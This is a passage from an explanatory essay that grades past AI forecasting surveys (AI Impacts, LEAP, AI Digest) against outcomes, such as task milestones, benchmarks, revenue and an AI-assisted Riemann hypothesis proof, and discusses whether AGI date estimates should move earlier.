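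Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up from AI by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model. This could mean they respond quickly to important evidence, or that they rely too heavily on one uncertain estimate, since METR itself thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. LEAP's experts gave their AGI dates six months before METR's estimate, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would have found it as persuasive.

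## How have the surveys' earlier forecasts held up?

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI by 2047 yet, but the surveys also asked when AI would do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. In 2023, the task forecasts from 2016 looked about right. Since then, AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than almost anyone expected. That progress is a good reason to doubt the surveys' late dates for intellectual work, but it is weaker evidence about when machines will be able to do everything.

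### What a score can show

One outcome can't show whether a 50% forecast was good. If a survey gives AI an even chance of winning at poker by 2020, either result is compatible with the forecast. Many forecasts can be tested together, because if they were good, AI should have done about half of the tasks by their 50% years. This test is weaker than the number of tasks suggests, though, since a single new system can complete several at once.

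Counting surprises before all the forecast dates have passed also exaggerates how often AI arrives early. AI can beat a forecast at any time before its date, but a task can't be counted as late until that date has passed. It is safer to look only at tasks whose dates have passed.

One part of the HLMI forecast can now be checked. In 2016, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it didn't arrive. They considered this the most likely outcome, but so would someone who had put the chance at 1% or 30%.

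Good forecasts over three years don't guarantee good ones over 30. A researcher may know that a colleague's robot can almost fold a shirt, which helps with a forecast for next year but hardly helps with one for 2050. Scoring the short-term forecasts can still show whether respondents' dates tend to be too early or too late, and whether respondents know which tasks are hardest. This knowledge matters for forecasting HLMI, which arrives only when machines can do every task.

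### Eight tasks from the surveys

AI Impacts told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not any lab chose to. People who grade the forecasts usually look for a public demonstration, so they may date a task's feasibility too late or miss a feasible task that no lab has attempted.

The table compares forecasts with outcomes. The 2016 forecasts come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and the 2023 forecast from Grace and colleagues. Each forecast date is the survey year plus the published wait. The outcomes for the 2016 tasks are Scott Alexander's judgments in *Through a Glass Darkly* (*Asterisk*, June 2023). The mathematics result comes from Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

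| Task | Survey | 50% year | When AI did it | Source for outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2020 | 2019 | Alexander |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | Not by June 2023 | Alexander |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2016 | 2024 | 2021 | Alexander |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 | Alexander |
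| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2016 | 2049 | Not by June 2023 | Alexander |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Not by June 2023 | Alexander |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2016 | 2028 | Not by June 2023 | Alexander |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | 2026, with human guidance | Williams |

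AI may have done some of the tasks marked "not by June 2023" since then. Respondents expected AI to master Angry Birds sooner than any other task in the 2016 survey, but the lack of a demonstration may be only weak evidence that AI can't do it, because a leading lab has little reason to spend a year on the game.

### The 2016 forecasts looked good in 2023

Alexander judged that the 2016 respondents had got AI progress "just right". By his count, AI managed six tasks earlier than they expected and six later, including some it was overdue to manage but still had not. The only serious miss he found was Angry Birds, which respondents had been 90% sure AI would have mastered by the time he checked.

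His count includes tasks that weren't due yet, but the forecasts also hold up under the fairer test of counting only those that were. By the dates he used, 11 of the 32 tasks were due by 2023, and AI had done five of them, about as close to half as possible with 11 tasks.

The verdict depends on how he graded the tasks. His dates differ from the published ones, probably because he took the median of respondents' answers rather than the year from the combined curve. He counts the school essay as arriving on time, in 2023, but that was three years earlier than the published forecast. He also counts two tasks, transcribing speech and making a video of a scene from a new angle, as done in his table for the 2016 survey but not in his table for the 2022 one. Without them, only four tasks came early.

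The 2022 survey did much worse. Alexander, writing in mid-2023, found that nine tasks had come earlier than its respondents predicted. None could have come later yet, since the earliest predicted date in his table was 2024. But respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. If each of the 32 tasks had a 10% chance, about three should have come that early.

Some of the nine had happened before the survey began. The program Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, yet in 2022 respondents expected AI to reach that level in 2027. The question may have confused them because AI had already reached that level, or they may not have agreed that it had. Neither explanation applies to the five tasks that, according to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT completed three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

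They were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would do first. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

### Is AGI always 20 years away?

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. If a hard but possible task always sounds about six years away, people will say 2022 when asked in 2016, and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI does the task in 2023, the 2016 respondents will look perceptive and the 2022 respondents foolish, although both reasoned the same way.

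The surveys partly fit this pattern. In Alexander's comparison, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later between 2016 and 2022, half of the six years it would have moved if researchers had kept predicting the same wait. Grace and colleagues report that of 18 tasks they compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. It is hard to see what researchers could have learned about AI in those years to justify later dates for most tasks.

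The best-known evidence that people keep predicting AGI the same number of years ahead comes from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. It examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those that were still open, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. These findings seemed to show that expertise was no help in predicting AGI and that people were far too confident in their predictions.

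The finding that experts predict no better than other people rested on a mistake. In 2016, Katja Grace pointed out that the public dataset didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person had arrived at a prediction, and they agreed that this was an error. The correction removes the evidence for that finding, but it doesn't show that experts predict well.

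The cluster at 15 to 25 years has a different weakness because it comes mostly from people who chose to make a public prediction, and someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to make one. When AI Impacts approached researchers individually, their combined forecast put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Only the last falls within 15 to 25 years, and the wait shrank by much more than the seven years that passed. A fixed wait therefore describes the forecasts for tasks better than those for HLMI.

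Every prediction of AGI by 2000 was too early, while most of the surprises since 2022 have come from forecasts that were too late. Adding years to every forecast to correct for the old mistake would have made the recent ones less accurate.

### Mathematics came decades early

In June 2023, Alexander could say little about the tasks that respondents to the 2016 survey expected to take longest, because AI hadn't done any of them. Those tasks were proving publishable theorems (forecast for 2059), matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition for university students (2050) and writing a bestseller (2049). AI has since made major progress in mathematics, which the first two tasks involve.

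According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. This doesn't quite complete the theorem-proving task, which requires AI to work routinely and autonomously and to come up with the theorems itself. But the forecast of 2059 now looks about three decades too late.

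The 2023 survey added a harder task, in which AI takes a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and solves one "without more input from humans". Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing this within 27 years, the longest wait for any of the survey's 39 tasks.

Three years later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

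The proof doesn't fully meet the survey's wording, because Alpöge took part. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by his own account, he steered the work, starting in an easier setting and then moving to another where he might be able to combine two ideas. Claude made an important suggestion near the end. A strict grader could count the task as not yet done.

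However, solving a less famous problem could also complete the task, as could the solution OpenAI released in September to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Respondents were also asked when a leading lab could do it, which may be earlier than when one does. Even if AI needs several more years to work entirely alone, the forecast of 2050 will have been far too late.

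Other groups also expected a longer wait. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The Riemann proof counts even though humans guided the AI, because the forecast includes substantial help. The experts correctly thought such a result more likely than not, but the proof came about a year after the report and 14 years before the deadline.

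AI Impacts released a report on its delayed 2024 survey, in September 2026 judging by the file's web address. According to Todd, who cites it, the new median date for solving such a problem is about 2054, even later than in 2023. Todd was as surprised as the researchers, because he had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027.

### Forecasts for 2025

The survey by AI Digest and the AI Futures Project provides a more recent test, because respondents forecast a single year that has now ended. The table shows selected results reported by Epoch AI. The first five rows are benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems.

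| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very difficult mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
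| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, and two were almost exact. But some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model while the survey was open. This is why two rows have a second starting value. On FrontierMath, o3's score was already more than halfway from 2% to the final score.

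Respondents were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected public concern to grow much more than it did. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, since the companies were actually earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But most respondents seem to have considered at most a tripling of revenue, which would have brought it to only $19.2 billion even from the correct figure.

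The organisers devoted half of the survey to skills related to AI research, which favoured the respondents because these skills have plenty of past scores to extrapolate from and most respondents already followed the field closely. A survey about household robots or hospital staffing would have tested knowledge that they were less likely to have.

### Forecasts for 2026

LEAP's panelists made a similar forecast in spring 2026. They estimated the longest software tasks, by METR's measure, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median estimates of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

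The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that experts expected by December had therefore happened in less than three weeks. Anyone who answered in the last few days could have taken the new result into account, which may have raised the medians.

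There won't be a final score until the end of the year, but the forecast was probably too low. Todd, a panel member, predicted about six hours, and in October he thought his prediction was on track.

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, that experts had done better but still expected progress to be too slow, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He estimated that what leaders said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

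Todd's most striking example is FrontierMath. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Several months before Todd's forecast, the AI Digest respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. If both surveys referred to the same version of the test, the AI Digest respondents, a self-selected group of enthusiasts, were more accurate than a panel chosen for its expertise.

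Forecasts of business results were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth.

Todd's selection is somewhat biased towards forecasts that were too slow. Several were for the end of 2026, so in October he could count the ones AI had already beaten, but not the ones it would miss. He acknowledges that revenue may fall short of his own forecast of $225 billion. He also argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so faster progress supports his earlier position. Neither problem can explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath.

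His ranking of the groups is less well supported. On LEAP's question about the length of software tasks, superforecasters gave a slightly higher figure than experts, so they can't have underestimated progress more than the experts did. Superforecasters may have adjusted their forecasts after their earlier misses.

AI's optimists look much worse on AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades what it calls "the loudest public predictions". By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and judged only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

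These results contradict Todd's less than they seem to. Widely publicized predictions tend to be bold, so a list of them will contain many that were too early. The Ledger also counts a forecast as a miss if it comes true six months late, while Todd would call it slightly optimistic. The 20% success rate also means little because it is based on only five forecasts.

### Should the AGI date move earlier?

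The simplest response to these results is to move the surveys' AGI dates earlier. Researchers, panelists and superforecasters have all underestimated recent progress, and the largest errors were in forecasts for the tasks expected to take longest. If researchers were wrong by more than 20 years about a famous mathematical problem, they could be just as wrong about HLMI. Even forecasters known for predicting early dates have been surprised. In August 2026, the most bullish forecaster among Lifland and colleagues gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a leading company's researchers before 2029. By November, the whole group thought this was likely to happen in 2027.

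The scores don't show how far to move the date, however. A mathematical problem that respondents expected to take 27 years took three. If the 24-year wait for HLMI shrank in the same proportion, HLMI would have arrived in the middle of 2026. The Riemann proof is also one of the most extreme surprises available, and a correction based on such a case will nearly always be too large.

The opposing view is that success on single tasks is weak evidence of progress towards doing every task. AI can master mathematics, programming and essay writing without bringing HLMI any closer if robots still can't wire a house. Mathematics may also be unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can check a proof and give the system immediate feedback. Epoch AI similarly points out that research benchmarks give quick feedback on neatly defined problems, unlike most real research. AI's small effect on employment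 so far also fits this view, although AI revenue has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected.

This is a strong objection to moving the HLMI date by decades, but it doesn't justify leaving the date unchanged. Respondents thought mathematics would be among the last things AI mastered. In 2023 they gave AI a 50% chance of wiring a new house by 2040 and of solving a long-standing mathematical problem by 2050. When choosing occupations that would be among the last to become automatable, they also most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics. Anyone whose late date depended on those jobs now has good reason to give an earlier one, particularly for full automation of labor, which respondents put in 2116.

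Someone who expected physical work to take longest has much less reason to change their forecast. Laundry folding was already overdue in 2023, so the forecasts for robots may have been too optimistic while those for mathematics were too pessimistic. Moving every date earlier by the same amount would improve the mathematics forecasts but make the robot forecasts worse. Forecasts for AGI defined as only non-physical work, as in LEAP, should therefore move earlier by more than forecasts for HLMI, which also includes physical work.
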